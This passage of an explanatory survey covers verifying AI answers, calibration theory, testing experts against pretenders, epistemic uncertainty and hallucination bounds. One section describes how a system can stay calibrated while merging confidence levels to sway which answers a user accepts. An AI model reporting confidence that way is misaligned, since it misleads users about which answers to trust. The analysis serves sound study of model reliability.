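Amit and colleagues note that developers have since widely adopted a version of their practice method, called "reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards". Using a checker during training can make a model more accurate, but the answers it later gives users have no guarantee unless someone runs the checker on them too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes the same distinction between most work on provers and verifiers, which uses verification for training, and self-proving models, where the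 verifier checks every answer.

Other researchers train the verifier as well, as in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024). This extends checking to tasks for which nobody can write a verifier by hand, but a trained verifier can itself be wrong. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves that some kinds of verifier, if they learn only from recorded examples of an expert's checking, either reject a fixed share of correct reasoning however many examples they see, or accept wrong reasoning at a rate that shrinks only in proportion to the number of examples. Training on an expert's corrections of the verifier's own attempts works much better. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over familiar cases, so the user again has to judge where the verifier is competent.

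### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

Proof assistants such as Lean, which first appeared in 2013, are general-purpose checkers for mathematics. People or AI systems write a proof in Lean's formal language, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Maier (2026) observes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong, so Claude's or Alpöge's confidence would have been weak evidence that the proof was correct. The Lean community certified the proof the next day, before anyone could have read it.

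*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relates the community's checks to four questions the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier. The first was whether the statement in Lean means the same as the hypothesis that mathematicians have in mind. The others were whether the code runs through Lean without errors, whether the theorem at the end is really the one announced, and whether the proof relies on a flaw in the kernel. None of these checks requires following the argument, and they don't explain why the hypothesis is true. On the day of the certification, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by a human author. That draft had no formal version, so readers had to examine the argument itself. Within hours, some of them had used AI models and reported problems.

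Only people can answer Buzzard's first question, because Lean has no access to what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had added a formal statement to Lean's main library long before the proof existed. Under this statement, every input where the zeta function is zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. It is only a few lines long, so mathematicians can compare it with the textbook version. If it had mistakenly excluded too many inputs, Lean might have accepted a correct proof of something trivial.

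### Where checking doesn't help

Most tasks people give AI systems have no specification this exact. No formal statement defines a good translation of a poem or sensible advice to a patient. Even when a specification exists, a checker tests only what the specification covers. Freivalds' test can confirm that $C$ is the product of $A$ and $B$, but not that $A$ was the matrix the user needed.

A checker also needs an answer to check, so it can't be used to predict which tasks will succeed. If attempts take little computing and are harmless, the system doesn't need a prediction, because it can try the task, run the check, and defer if the check fails. It does need one if an attempt takes a month of computing or has effects that nobody can undo.

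A failed search does not show that there is nothing to find. For example, no prime up to 79 divides 8,051, but the next prime, 83, does. Someone looking for a factor can know when to stop, because a number that isn't prime must have a prime factor no larger than its square root, which for 8,051 is just under 90. Searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic have no such computable limit.

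## Calibrated confidence and why it does not show competence

When nobody can check an answer, a user may have only the system's stated confidence to judge it by. A natural test of that confidence is calibration, which compares it with how often the system is right. Statisticians studied this test long before language models existed, usually with weather forecasters as the example, and found that a forecaster can pass it without knowing anything about the weather.

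### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Suppose a forecaster announces every evening the probability of rain for the next day, then learns whether it rained. He is a Bayesian, so he starts with probabilities for every possible sequence of weather and derives each forecast from them, given what he has seen so far. His probabilities are coherent, which means that no combination of bets he considers fair would guarantee him a loss. Philip Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that such a forecaster must be certain that he will be calibrated in the long run.

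The theorem allows any rule for choosing test days that uses only what the forecaster knows the evening before. The rule could pick all Tuesdays, all days after rain, or all days with a forecast near 30%. Let $\pi_k$ be the average forecast over the test days up to day $k$, and $p_k$ the share of those days on which it rained. If the rule picks infinitely many days, the forecaster assigns probability 1 to $p_k - \pi_k$ tending to 0.

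The proof treats each forecast as a bet. If the forecast is $x$, the bet wins $1-x$ when it rains and loses $x$ when it doesn't.

1. By the forecaster's own probabilities, every such bet is fair, whatever happened before.
2. Reduce the stake on the $n$th test day to $1/n$. A full-stake bet has a variance of at most 1/4, so the variances of all the reduced bets add up to at most $\frac14\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots\right)$, which is about 0.41.
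3. When the total variance of a series of fair bets is finite, the running total of gains settles down to a finite number with probability 1.
4. The average full-stake gain, which is $p_k-\pi_k$, must then shrink to 0. If it stayed above 1%, for example, the reduced gains would grow like 1% of $1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots$, which has no limit.

Every probability in this proof is the forecaster's own, so the theorem doesn't show that he forecasts well. In a comment on the paper, Joseph Kadane described a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent, and so is certain of being calibrated.

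The theorem also makes it hard for a forecaster to learn from a bad record. Suppose he has said 30% on 1,000 days and it rained on only 200 of them. By his own probabilities, the chance of so little rain was less than one in a hundred billion. An onlooker would start reading his "30%" as 20%, but the forecaster's 30% for tomorrow already takes his record into account. If he changed it to 20%, he would be giving one event two different probabilities on the same information. Dawid concluded that a coherent forecaster must disregard evidence that he is miscalibrated, however strong it is.

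Dawid found it hard to accept that a coherent forecaster must give his own miscalibration probability zero, because miscalibration can happen and a reasonable person would allow for it. He saw no such difficulty for a medical diagnosis program, since doctors use it only while it seems to work and otherwise modify or replace it. He thought a forecaster should treat his own probabilities just as tentatively, but admitted that this would be incoherent.

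### A sequence that defeats any given rule

Dawid wondered whether some coherent forecaster could avoid the conflict by being calibrated whatever happened. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proves that none can. Dawid gave a different argument the same year, which Belot (2013) presents in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*. The argument applies to every rule that turns the weather so far into a definite forecast. Someone who knew the rule and controlled the snow could work out the forecast each day, make it snow if the forecast was below 50%, and keep the day dry otherwise.

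One of Dawid's examples of a Bayesian rule forecasts $(r+1)/(n+2)$ after $r$ snowy days out of $n$. The person in control would produce this sequence:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 |
| Weather | dry | snow | dry | snow | dry | snow |

If it never snows when the forecast probability is 1/2 or higher and always snows when it is lower, every forecasting rule is badly calibrated. Over an endless run of days, at least one of these two groups is infinite, and in that group the average forecast differs from the frequency of snow by at least 50 percentage points. This is a diagonal argument, like the proof about the halting problem, because it uses the rule's own forecasts to choose weather that makes them wrong.

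A less exact test, one that groups nearby forecasts together, would miss the failure in the table. The forecasts all approach 50% and it snows on half the days, so the rule looks well calibrated, even though its forecasts never reflect an obvious pattern in the snowfall.

Dawid's theorem allows for a sequence in which the weather always goes against the forecasts, because the forecaster gives that sequence probability zero. He gives each day's actual weather a probability of at most one half, so he gives the first $n$ days at most $2^{-n}$. Belot objects that calibration failures are typical in the topologist's sense. Suppose two players take turns adding blocks of days to a sequence. Whatever the first player does, the second can ruin the rule's calibration by choosing weather that goes against the forecasts for long enough on each turn. Topologists regard a set of sequences as negligible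 if the second player can always keep the resulting sequence out of it. The set on which a rule is calibrated is therefore negligible, although the Bayesian who uses the rule gives it probability 1. Neither way of measuring size establishes how often real weather goes against the forecasts like this.

### Passing the test without knowing the subject

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster who chooses his forecasts partly at random can be calibrated even if someone who controls the snow tries to prevent it. She may know his method and the whole history, but she must settle the weather before he makes the day's random draw, so she has to predict his forecast. He can then be calibrated as precisely as he likes, with a probability as close to 1 as he likes, on every sequence of weather. If she sees the forecast first, randomising doesn't help.

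To see roughly why randomizing works, suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between forecasting a 49% and a 51% chance of snow. An opponent who controls the weather can no longer make it snow on the 49% days and keep the 51% days dry, because she doesn't know which forecast he will choose. Both groups of days end up with about the same share of snow, and if that share moves away from one half, he shifts his two forecasts toward it. Sergiu Hart's proof is more general. If the forecaster knew how his opponent would set the chance of snow each day, he could announce that chance and be calibrated. By the minimax theorem of game theory, a player who could do well against every strategy if he knew it in advance also has one random strategy that does as well, on average, against all of them.

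This method uses no meteorology, so Foster and Hart (2022) argue in *Calibeating* that a calibration score can't identify expertise, because anyone can make it as small as they like. They recommend the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0). It is the sum of two parts, and lower is better for both. The calibration score measures how far each stated probability is from the actual frequency, and the refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases with the same stated probability.

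The earlier system that got 800 of 1,000 questions right flagged 230 of its answers as doubtful. It was right on 93.5% of the unflagged answers and 34.8% of the flagged ones. The table compares it with the equally accurate system that attached 80% confidence to every answer.

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every answer | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
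| 93.5% unflagged, 34.8% flagged | 0 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| 95% unflagged, 50% flagged | 0.005 | 0.099 | 0.104 |

The first two systems are perfectly calibrated, and the second scores better only because its confidence shows which answers to distrust. The third is overconfident, especially about its flagged answers, but is still far more useful than the first.

The second system's overconfidence is also easy to correct without changing the system itself. Foster and Hart prove that any forecaster's predictions can be adjusted as they arrive to remove the calibration error without losing the forecaster's expertise. One simple method replaces each forecast with how often the event has occurred so far when the forecaster gave that same forecast. No such procedure can separate the first system's right answers from its wrong ones, because the system gives both the same number.

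Calibrated confidence doesn't show competence in mathematics either. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) points out that a predictor can be nearly calibrated on a fixed supply of logical statements by always giving the fraction that are true as its confidence. This method is far simpler than a logical inductor, and it doesn't help determine whether any particular statement is true.

Calibration still has some value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) notes that someone who relies on a miscalibrated forecaster can lose money on bets that look favourable. The paper treats calibration as a minimal requirement, and sharper predictions as better among forecasters who meet it.

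### Telling experts from pretenders

Economists have asked whether some other test could expose a pretender. A useful test must pass real experts, and this requirement lets pretenders in. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni showed that if a test ends after a fixed number of days and almost always passes someone who knows the true probabilities, a pretender can almost always pass it too. This again follows from the minimax theorem. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) explains that pretenders can also beat every test that uses only an expert's actual forecasts and the outcomes that followed. It constructs a test that they can't beat, which therefore has to use more than that record.

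Tests are better at telling experts from pretenders when a real expert is present for comparison. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) describes a method by Feinberg and Stewart that checks calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and an expert says 90% on some days and 10% on the others, while a pretender always says 50%. The pretender looks perfectly calibrated when judged alone. But on the days when the expert says 90% and the pretender says 50%, it rains 90% of the time, so the pretender fails. The expert passes whatever the others do, and a pretender has a chance of passing only for a topologically small set of weather processes.

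Another comparison multiplies together the probabilities each forecaster gave to the actual outcomes. If the expert gives the actual outcome 90% on nine days and 10% on a tenth, her product is about 40 times the pretender's. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) reports Al-Najjar and Weinstein's result that either such a test identifies the informed expert or the pretender's forecasts come close to hers, in which case the user loses little by trusting the wrong person. Neither result helps if everyone in the comparison is a pretender.

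In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) propose a different idea of expertise, as the ability to find things out. A client, Alice, offers a contract to an adviser, Bob, and sees whether he accepts it. Under the contract, she pays him to pick the result he thinks is least likely, and he owes her a penalty if it happens.

Suppose that a treatment succeeds with probability 3/4 or 1/4, and that a pilot study costing $50 identifies the correct probability three times in four. Alice offers $380 with a penalty of $800. A pretender who thinks both probabilities equally likely expects to pay the penalty half the time, so he would lose $20 on average and declines. An expert with the same opinion can run the pilot study first, which cuts her chance of paying the penalty to 3/8. She then gains $30 on average after paying for the study.

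Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that if experts can't learn anything new, every contract acceptable to all of them is also acceptable to every pretender. Even when experts can learn, no contract that all of them accept can deter every pretender. A pretender who is sure that the treatment succeeds three times in four expects to gain $180, and so signs. Alice also needs to know roughly what a study costs and how much it helps, and Bob must care only about his average gain.

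A forecaster can also pass a calibration test while hiding what she knows. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies an informed expert who chooses her forecasts to influence a decision. She can merge cases with different probabilities and announce their average. Suppose that half of a system's answers have a 40% chance of being right and half an 80% chance, and that the user accepts every answer with a stated confidence of at least 60%. If the system reports these probabilities honestly, the user accepts only the better half, and the selective risk is 20%. If it states 60% for every answer, the user accepts them all and the selective risk rises to 40%, although the system is still perfectly calibrated.

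### Belot's charge of compulsory arrogance

*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) argues that the Bayesian's certainty is an objection to Bayesianism ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). Suppose an agent sees an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the sequence is periodic. No finite amount of data can settle this, because every finite string has both periodic and non-periodic continuations. Belot calls an agent open-minded if, whatever it has seen, some further data would bring its probability for "periodic" to at least one half and other data would bring it below one half.

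Some sequences of digits keep such an agent changing its mind forever, by repeatedly raising its probability to one half or more and then lowering it again. For an open-minded agent, such sequences are typical in the topological sense. Adjusting the agent's initial probabilities to handle some of them makes it fail on others. Other methods of judging the sequence fail too, but a Bayesian must also give probability zero to its own failure. Belot complains that a person can't coherently adopt a set of probabilities as the best available for a hard problem and also think there is some chance that it will never lead to the truth.

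Bayesians could reply by refusing to be open-minded. Belot answers with the example of a physical system that may be chaotic or may have a very complicated period. It would be strange if rationality required an observer to believe that some finite set of observations would permanently settle which it is.

Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, rejects countable additivity, an assumption behind the convergence theorems. It requires the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true to equal the sum of their separate probabilities. This rules out, for example, a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number, in which each ticket has probability zero but one is certain to win. Bayesians who give up this requirement may doubt that they will reach the truth. But *Deceptive credences* (2021) argues that the "modest" probabilities Elga proposed, and similar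 ones by Nielsen and Stewart, can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis.

Another reply is that nobody sees infinitely many data, so the question should be about a large finite number. Coherence then permits some doubt. A forecaster who says 30% on 1,000 days gives a chance of roughly one in 2,000 that the event's frequency will fall outside 25% to 35%. This removes the strict certainty, but he calculated that chance from the same probabilities that are in question, so if they are badly wrong, it is too.

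### Methods that rate themselves best

In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis asked how much it counts in favour of a method of reasoning if using it leads one to endorse it. An inductive method turns evidence into degrees of belief, so it can be used to estimate the accuracy of various methods, including itself. Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimates, no rival is more accurate. He compares choosing a method to choosing between consumer magazines that also rank consumer magazines, where a reader would need to know which magazine to trust before relying on its ranking.

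A method is immodest if, by its own estimates, no rival is better. Immodesty is no reason to trust a method. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who looks into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing is reliable, and sees the answer "Yes". But a lack of immodesty is a reason to distrust a method, because anyone who fully trusted its estimates would have to switch to a rival.

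How much the requirement excludes depends on the measure of accuracy. Lewis applied it to a family of methods devised by Rudolf Carnap, which add $\lambda$ imaginary observations, spread evenly over the possible kinds, to the real ones. The rule $(r+1)/(n+2)$ is the case of two kinds with $\lambda=2$. Using one of Carnap's measures, Lewis proved that exactly one of these methods is immodest on any given sample. If the sample is uniform, that method has $\lambda=0$, so after seeing one black raven it gives probability 1 that the next raven will be black. Lewis took this as a reason to change the measure or consider more methods. Spielman, in *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Methods*, objected that all the admissible methods in the family are immodest, which would make the requirement useless for choosing among them.

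Under the Brier score, every coherent forecaster expects the lowest penalty from announcing his own probabilities. If his probability of rain is 70%, his expected penalty for announcing $x$ is $0.7(1-x)^2+0.3x^2$, which is lowest at 70%, where it is 0.21, and rises to 0.22 at 80%. The calculation is the same for an expert and for Kadane's believer in odd-numbered days. A system's high estimate of its own accuracy is therefore no evidence of its competence if any coherent system would make the same estimate.

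### How to correct one's own confidence

David Christensen describes a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism when someone reminds her that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* explains why coherence alone gives her no way to use this evidence that her judgement is unreliable. If she is 99% sure of the diagnosis and knows that she is, she can give a probability of at most 1% to being confident and wrong, because being wrong means that there is no embolism. She may know that tired doctors are often wrong, but she can't apply this to herself without first lowering her confidence in the diagnosis.

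Christensen argues that a tired doctor has to "bracket" her medical evidence, which means that she stops relying on her own reading of it. Her tiredness isn't evidence about the patient, and a rested colleague who reached the same diagnosis from the same tests would have no reason to doubt it. Bracketing may therefore leave her unable to give good evidence the weight it deserves.

Under one calibration rule, a person's confidence in a conclusion should match how often people in their condition are right. Suppose Anton and Ana draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and Anton is right about what it supports. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. Under the rule, each should be 60% confident in their own conclusion, so Anton gets no credit for reasoning well. An amended rule requires 60% confidence in whichever conclusion the evidence supports. This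 is fairer to Anton, but Ana can't follow it because she doesn't know that she misread the evidence.

Sherrilyn Roush starts from a calibration curve, which gives the objective probability $y$ that a claim is true when a particular person believes it to degree $x$. Writing $PR$ for objective probability, her rule is

$$P\big(q \mid P(q)=x \text{ and } PR(q \mid P(q)=x)=y\big)=y.$$

For example, an eyewitness who is 95% sure, and learns that witnesses like her are right 70% of the time when they are that sure, should lower her confidence to 70%. Someone who learns that she tends to be underconfident should raise hers. The rule uses a person's original judgement as well as her record, because the judgement determines which point on the calibration curve applies. Unlike Dawid's forecaster, she can be uncertain about her own reliability, because she treats it as a separate question. *Bayesian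 Re-Calibration* (Roush, 2017) extends the rule to uncertain evidence. If the witness gives equal chances to the 70% figure and to being perfectly calibrated, she should settle on 82.5%.

This correction improves calibration but not discrimination, which is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. If 100 witnesses are each 95% sure and 30 of them are wrong, the correction lowers all 100 to 70% without identifying the 30. When the curve rises throughout, so that higher confidence always goes with a higher chance of being right, the correction keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. A system can still use the corrected confidence to choose a better cut-off for deferring.

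Estimating a calibration curve also takes evidence, and Roush notes that nobody could collect enough in a lifetime to be certain of one person's curve for one claim in one set of circumstances. A doctor who wants to estimate his own curve needs to find out which of his patients really had an embolism. If he instead counted each diagnosis as correct because he felt sure of it, his record would look excellent, but he would learn nothing from it about his accuracy.

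## What feedback a system needs to learn what it does not know

A doctor who follows up her diagnoses learns one outcome per patient. With enough patients she can work out how often she is right when she feels 70% sure, but not why she is wrong the rest of the time. The tests may not give any doctor enough information to do better, or a specialist might have seen the answer. The difference matters for deferral, because handing a case to someone else helps only if that person can know more.

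Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world. Suppose a system forecasts the tosses of two coins. It knows that one is fair. The other, the fixed coin, has either two heads or two tails, and the system doesn't know which. It gives heads a 50% probability for both coins. Nobody can improve on that forecast for the fair coin, but anyone who has looked at the fixed coin can predict every toss.

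### What one toss can't reveal

Suppose there are many fixed coins, half with two heads and half with two tails, and the system can't tell them apart. If someone tosses each coin once, half the tosses come up heads, as they would with fair coins. If they toss each coin twice, the two tosses always match, whereas two tosses of a fair coin match only half the time.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether training on single outcomes could still reward a system for reporting its epistemic uncertainty honestly. Their system reports how much weight it gives each possible probability of heads. An honest report puts all the weight on 50% for the fair coin, and half on 0% and half on 100% for the fixed coin. A loss function $L(R,y)$ penalises the report $R$ once the outcome $y$ is known (1 for heads, 0 for tails).

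If a coin lands heads with probability $p$, the expected penalty is $p\,L(R,1)+(1-p)\,L(R,0)$. The system doesn't know $p$, so it averages over its belief $Q$ about $p$:

$$E_{p\sim Q}\big[p\,L(R,1)+(1-p)\,L(R,0)\big]=\bar p\,L(R,1)+(1-\bar p)\,L(R,0).$$

Only the average $\bar p$ remains on the right. Since $\bar p$ is 50% for both coins, any given report has the same expected penalty for both. A report that is uniquely best for the fair coin is therefore also uniquely best for the fixed coin, where it is dishonest. So no loss function on single outcomes makes honesty the only best policy for every belief.

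A loss that depends only on the average forecast, such as the Brier score of that average, does not penalize a system for reporting its epistemic uncertainty correctly, but it gives the system no reason to do so either. The theorem of Bengs and colleagues is worded too broadly and also excludes some losses of this kind.

Several machine-learning methods use losses that do worse than this. One common design averages an ordinary loss, such as the squared error, over the reported distribution. A system that claims to know the fixed coin is fair then receives a loss of 0.25 however the coin lands, while a system that reports honestly receives 0.5, because half the weight in its report is exactly right and half is completely wrong. Designers try to compensate by adding a penalty for reports that are too concentrated, but this also penalizes a system that does know its coin is fair.

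Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to start from prior assumptions, as Bayesian methods do. They argue that the alternative is to observe the true probabilities, which nobody can do. Observing two outcomes from the same case, such as two tosses of the same coin, is a useful approximation.

### Two answers to the same question

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Daniel Johnson and colleagues train a model on two independent answers to each question. The model predicts the first answer, then sees it and predicts the second. They compare this to a student who peeks at a neighbour's paper, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the material. Seeing one toss of a fair coin leaves the forecast for the next at 50%, while seeing one toss of a coin that always lands on the same side raises the forecast for that side to 100%.

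The size of the change measures what the model doesn't know. A coin with probability $p$ of heads lands heads twice with probability $p^2$, so a model that is calibrated on pairs gives two heads the average of $p^2$ over all the coins it can't tell apart. Subtracting the square of its ordinary forecast leaves the variance of $p$ among those coins:

$$V=P(\text{heads})\,\big[P(\text{heads again}\mid\text{heads})-P(\text{heads})\big].$$

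The variance is $0.5\times(0.5-0.5)=0$ for the fair coin and $0.5\times(1-0.5)=0.25$ for the fixed one, whose true probability is always 0.5 away from the forecast. If a calibrated model forecasts 50% for a group of coins with a variance of at most 0.0005, at least 95% of them must have a true probability between 40% and 60%.

Pairs of outcomes for the same input are useful even if the model is badly calibrated. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability $p$, the model forecasts $\hat p$, and two tosses give $y_1$ and $y_2$, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Because the tosses are independent, the product $(y_1-\hat p)(y_2-\hat p)$ equals $(p-\hat p)^2$ on average. Someone with enough pairs can therefore estimate how far the forecasts are from the true probabilities without observing those probabilities. Johnson and colleagues use this to derive error bounds for yes-or-no outcomes without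 assuming anything about how the probabilities arise. The bounds hold for a stated share of inputs, not for each one.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people who chose from ten labels. The models had to predict the share of people who chose each label and estimate the error in their predictions. One comparison method trained eight networks separately and used their disagreement to measure uncertainty. A harder version of the task had extra labels and photographs with scrambled centres. The table compares each method's estimated squared error with its actual squared error.

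| Method | Original: estimated | Original: actual | Harder: estimated | Harder: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Best model trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

On the harder task, the eight networks' error was almost three times as large, but they disagreed no more than before. They shared the same weakness, so their agreement was poor evidence that they were right.

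A language model may give a reply a low probability either because it doesn't know the answer or because the answer can be phrased in many ways. To tell these cases apart, Johnson and colleagues divide the probability of a reply by its probability after the model has seen an expert give that reply. If the model knows that a digit is 6 and there are twenty equally common true replies, each has a probability of 5% before and after, so the ratio is 1. If it has no idea which of ten digits is right, and each has only one phrasing, seeing the reply raises its probability from 10% to 100%, so the ratio is 0.1. For a model calibrated on pairs of expert replies, the share of its replies that an expert would never give is at most 1 minus the average ratio. If such replies are counted as errors, a system that answers only when the ratio is at least 0.95 has a selective risk of at most 5%.

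A small language model trained on true statements about the digits of π mostly kept within this bound. But some ratios were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few malformed replies had ratios of 10,000 or more. The experimenters therefore recommend rejecting replies whose ratio is far from 1 in either direction. In another test, a model learned to cross a frozen lake by imitating experts who knew where the ice was unsafe. The model itself could see the unsafe patch only half the time. When the patch was hidden, filtering by the ratio led the model to reject shortcuts that might be unsafe and take safe routes.

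### More than two answers

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any number of labels per input. In its example, a model gives a 50% probability, based on an X-ray, that a patient needs a cast. Two doctors who judge such X-rays independently will often disagree if the X-rays are ambiguous, but never if each one is clear to a doctor and only the model can't read it.

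Two labels per scan determine the average and variance of the hidden probabilities, but not their whole distribution. Suppose that in one group of scans, the probability that a doctor recommends a cast is 25% for half the scans and 75% for the rest. In a second group, it is 100% for an eighth of the scans, 0% for another eighth, and 50% for the rest. In both groups, two doctors agree on 62.5% of scans, and three doctors all agree on 43.75%. The groups first differ with four doctors, who all agree on 32.0% of scans in the first group and 34.4% in the second.

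With enough labels per input, a model can learn the whole distribution, and its estimate of how much uncertainty is due to chance is then right on average over all inputs that get the same prediction. This requires no assumptions about the world. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$ with $k$ labels per input, but the amount of data their procedure needs grows exponentially with $k$. For measures of uncertainty based on the Brier score, two labels per input are enough.

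Some outcomes happen only once. Nobody can rerun a patient's illness to see whether it would have gone differently. A second doctor's opinion provides a second label but not a second outcome, so it shows how much doctors disagree. If the doctors all learned the same mistake, a model trained on their labels will make it too, with high confidence.

### Facts that appear only once

Uncertainty about a question with a single right answer, such as a person's birthday, is entirely epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge rather than from chance. An ordinary probability can express it. A language model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 has represented its ignorance correctly, but if it then writes down a date picked at random, the reader sees only a confident statement.

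Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a calibrated model can be expected to state falsehoods after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to imitate a large body of text. Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can infer from other facts. The model makes false claims of this kind at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, even if that text contains no errors.

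The argument for counting facts that appear only once in the training text goes back to Alan Turing. If we remove one randomly chosen mention of a fact, the remaining text lacks that fact exactly when it appeared only once. So if 20% of the birthday mentions in the text are of birthdays that appear once, about 20% of the birthday mentions in further text of the same kind will be new. A calibrated model imitates that text, so it writes about unfamiliar people's birthdays roughly as often, but it has no way to pick the right date.

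Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". Let $s$ be the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, $N$ the number of examples, $m$ the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and $\delta$ the model's miscalibration. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\; s-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta.$$

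If a model is trained on a billion examples about birthdays, and 20% of them give a birthday that appears only once in the data, a perfectly calibrated model is wrong at least 18.9% of the time. An efficient algorithm nearly reaches this minimum, so the bound is close to the best possible.

A more general theorem connects producing answers with judging them. It uses a test in which each text is equally likely to be a valid training text or a random error. The test accepts a text when the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, where $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of possible errors. The theorem also uses $\delta$, the difference between how often the model and the training source produce accepted texts.

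1. The test accepts a random error with a probability equal to the share of errors it accepts. Since the model gives each of these a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, that share is at most the probability that the model writes an accepted error.
2. The test rejects a training text about as often as the model writes a rejected text, with a difference of at most $\delta$. Some of the rejected texts are valid. Each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal E|$, so if there are $|\mathcal V|$ valid texts, these add at most $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$. The rest are rejected errors.
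3. Adding the two gives twice the test's overall rate of mistakes. The model's own error rate is therefore at least this amount minus $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ and $\delta$.

When few possible texts are valid, a calibrated model makes errors wherever its probabilities can't separate valid texts from invalid ones.

"Calibrated" here describes how often the model writes each possible text, not the confidence it states. A chatbot that replies "I don't know" about every unfamiliar birthday may be miscalibrated in this sense, because the training text usually gives a date, but its stated confidence can still be accurate. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the view that hallucinations are inevitable. Their bound applies to models that imitate text, and later training can teach a model to abstain.

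Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, reduced hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating models so that they gave more probability to facts they had learned well. They also found that the relation between facts seen only once in training, miscalibration and hallucination varied a lot between kinds of model and data, so the bound can't precisely predict a model's error rate. *Innovation* (2026) adds further lower bounds and notes that the original one guarantees errors only if the probability of unseen facts exceeds an error term, which shrinks as the number of unseen statements grows.

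### Why true examples are not enough

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study when a separate detector trained on true statements can catch false ones. They start from a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. The detector sees the true statements of the actual world one at a time, in any order, and every one eventually appears. It can also check whether a language model would produce any given statement. After finitely many steps, it must settle correctly on whether the model ever produces a falsehood.

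In the paper's example, the statements are whole numbers, and in world $i$ the true ones are the multiples of $i$. If the actual world is number 2, a model that produces the multiples of 4 makes no errors, but one that produces the multiples of 3 does. A simple detector exists for this list of worlds, although the paper states that none does. The smallest number seen so far eventually equals $i$, which identifies the world, and the detector can then check the model's outputs one by one.

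Detection is impossible for a slightly different list. Suppose either every whole number counts as true or exactly one is false, and the model outputs every whole number. An adversary shows the detector 2, 3, 4 and so on but holds back 1. As soon as the detector outputs "hallucinates", the adversary shows 1, holds back the next number not yet shown, and continues.

- If the detector at some point stops outputting "hallucinates", the adversary holds back the same number forever. That number could be the false one, and then the detector is wrong.
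- If the detector keeps returning to "hallucinates", every number eventually appears. All of them are true, and the detector never settles on the right verdict.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that detecting a language model's false outputs is possible exactly when a learner could identify the actual world from the same examples, a problem that E. Mark Gold posed in 1967. A learner that can identify the world can check the model's outputs against it. Conversely, a learner that has a detector can use it to identify the world. The learner goes through a list of possible worlds, runs the detector on each as if it were a language model, and picks the earliest world that fits all the examples and passes the detector. True examples eventually rule out the worlds that lack some truth, and the detector rules out those that contain falsehoods. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that few lists of worlds allow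 identification.

Labelled false statements remove the obstacle for every list of worlds. As each false statement arrives, the detector checks whether the model would produce it and, if so, outputs "hallucinates". This works because any falsehood the model produces eventually arrives with its label.

This is a weak guarantee, since the detector learns nothing general about falsehood and only waits for the mistake to appear. There is no limit on how long that takes, and until then the detector wrongly judges the model to be free of mistakes. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a practical detector needs and what happens if some labels are wrong. They see the theorem as support for training on human feedback, but it shows only that false examples carry information that true ones lack.

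### Grading that rewards guessing

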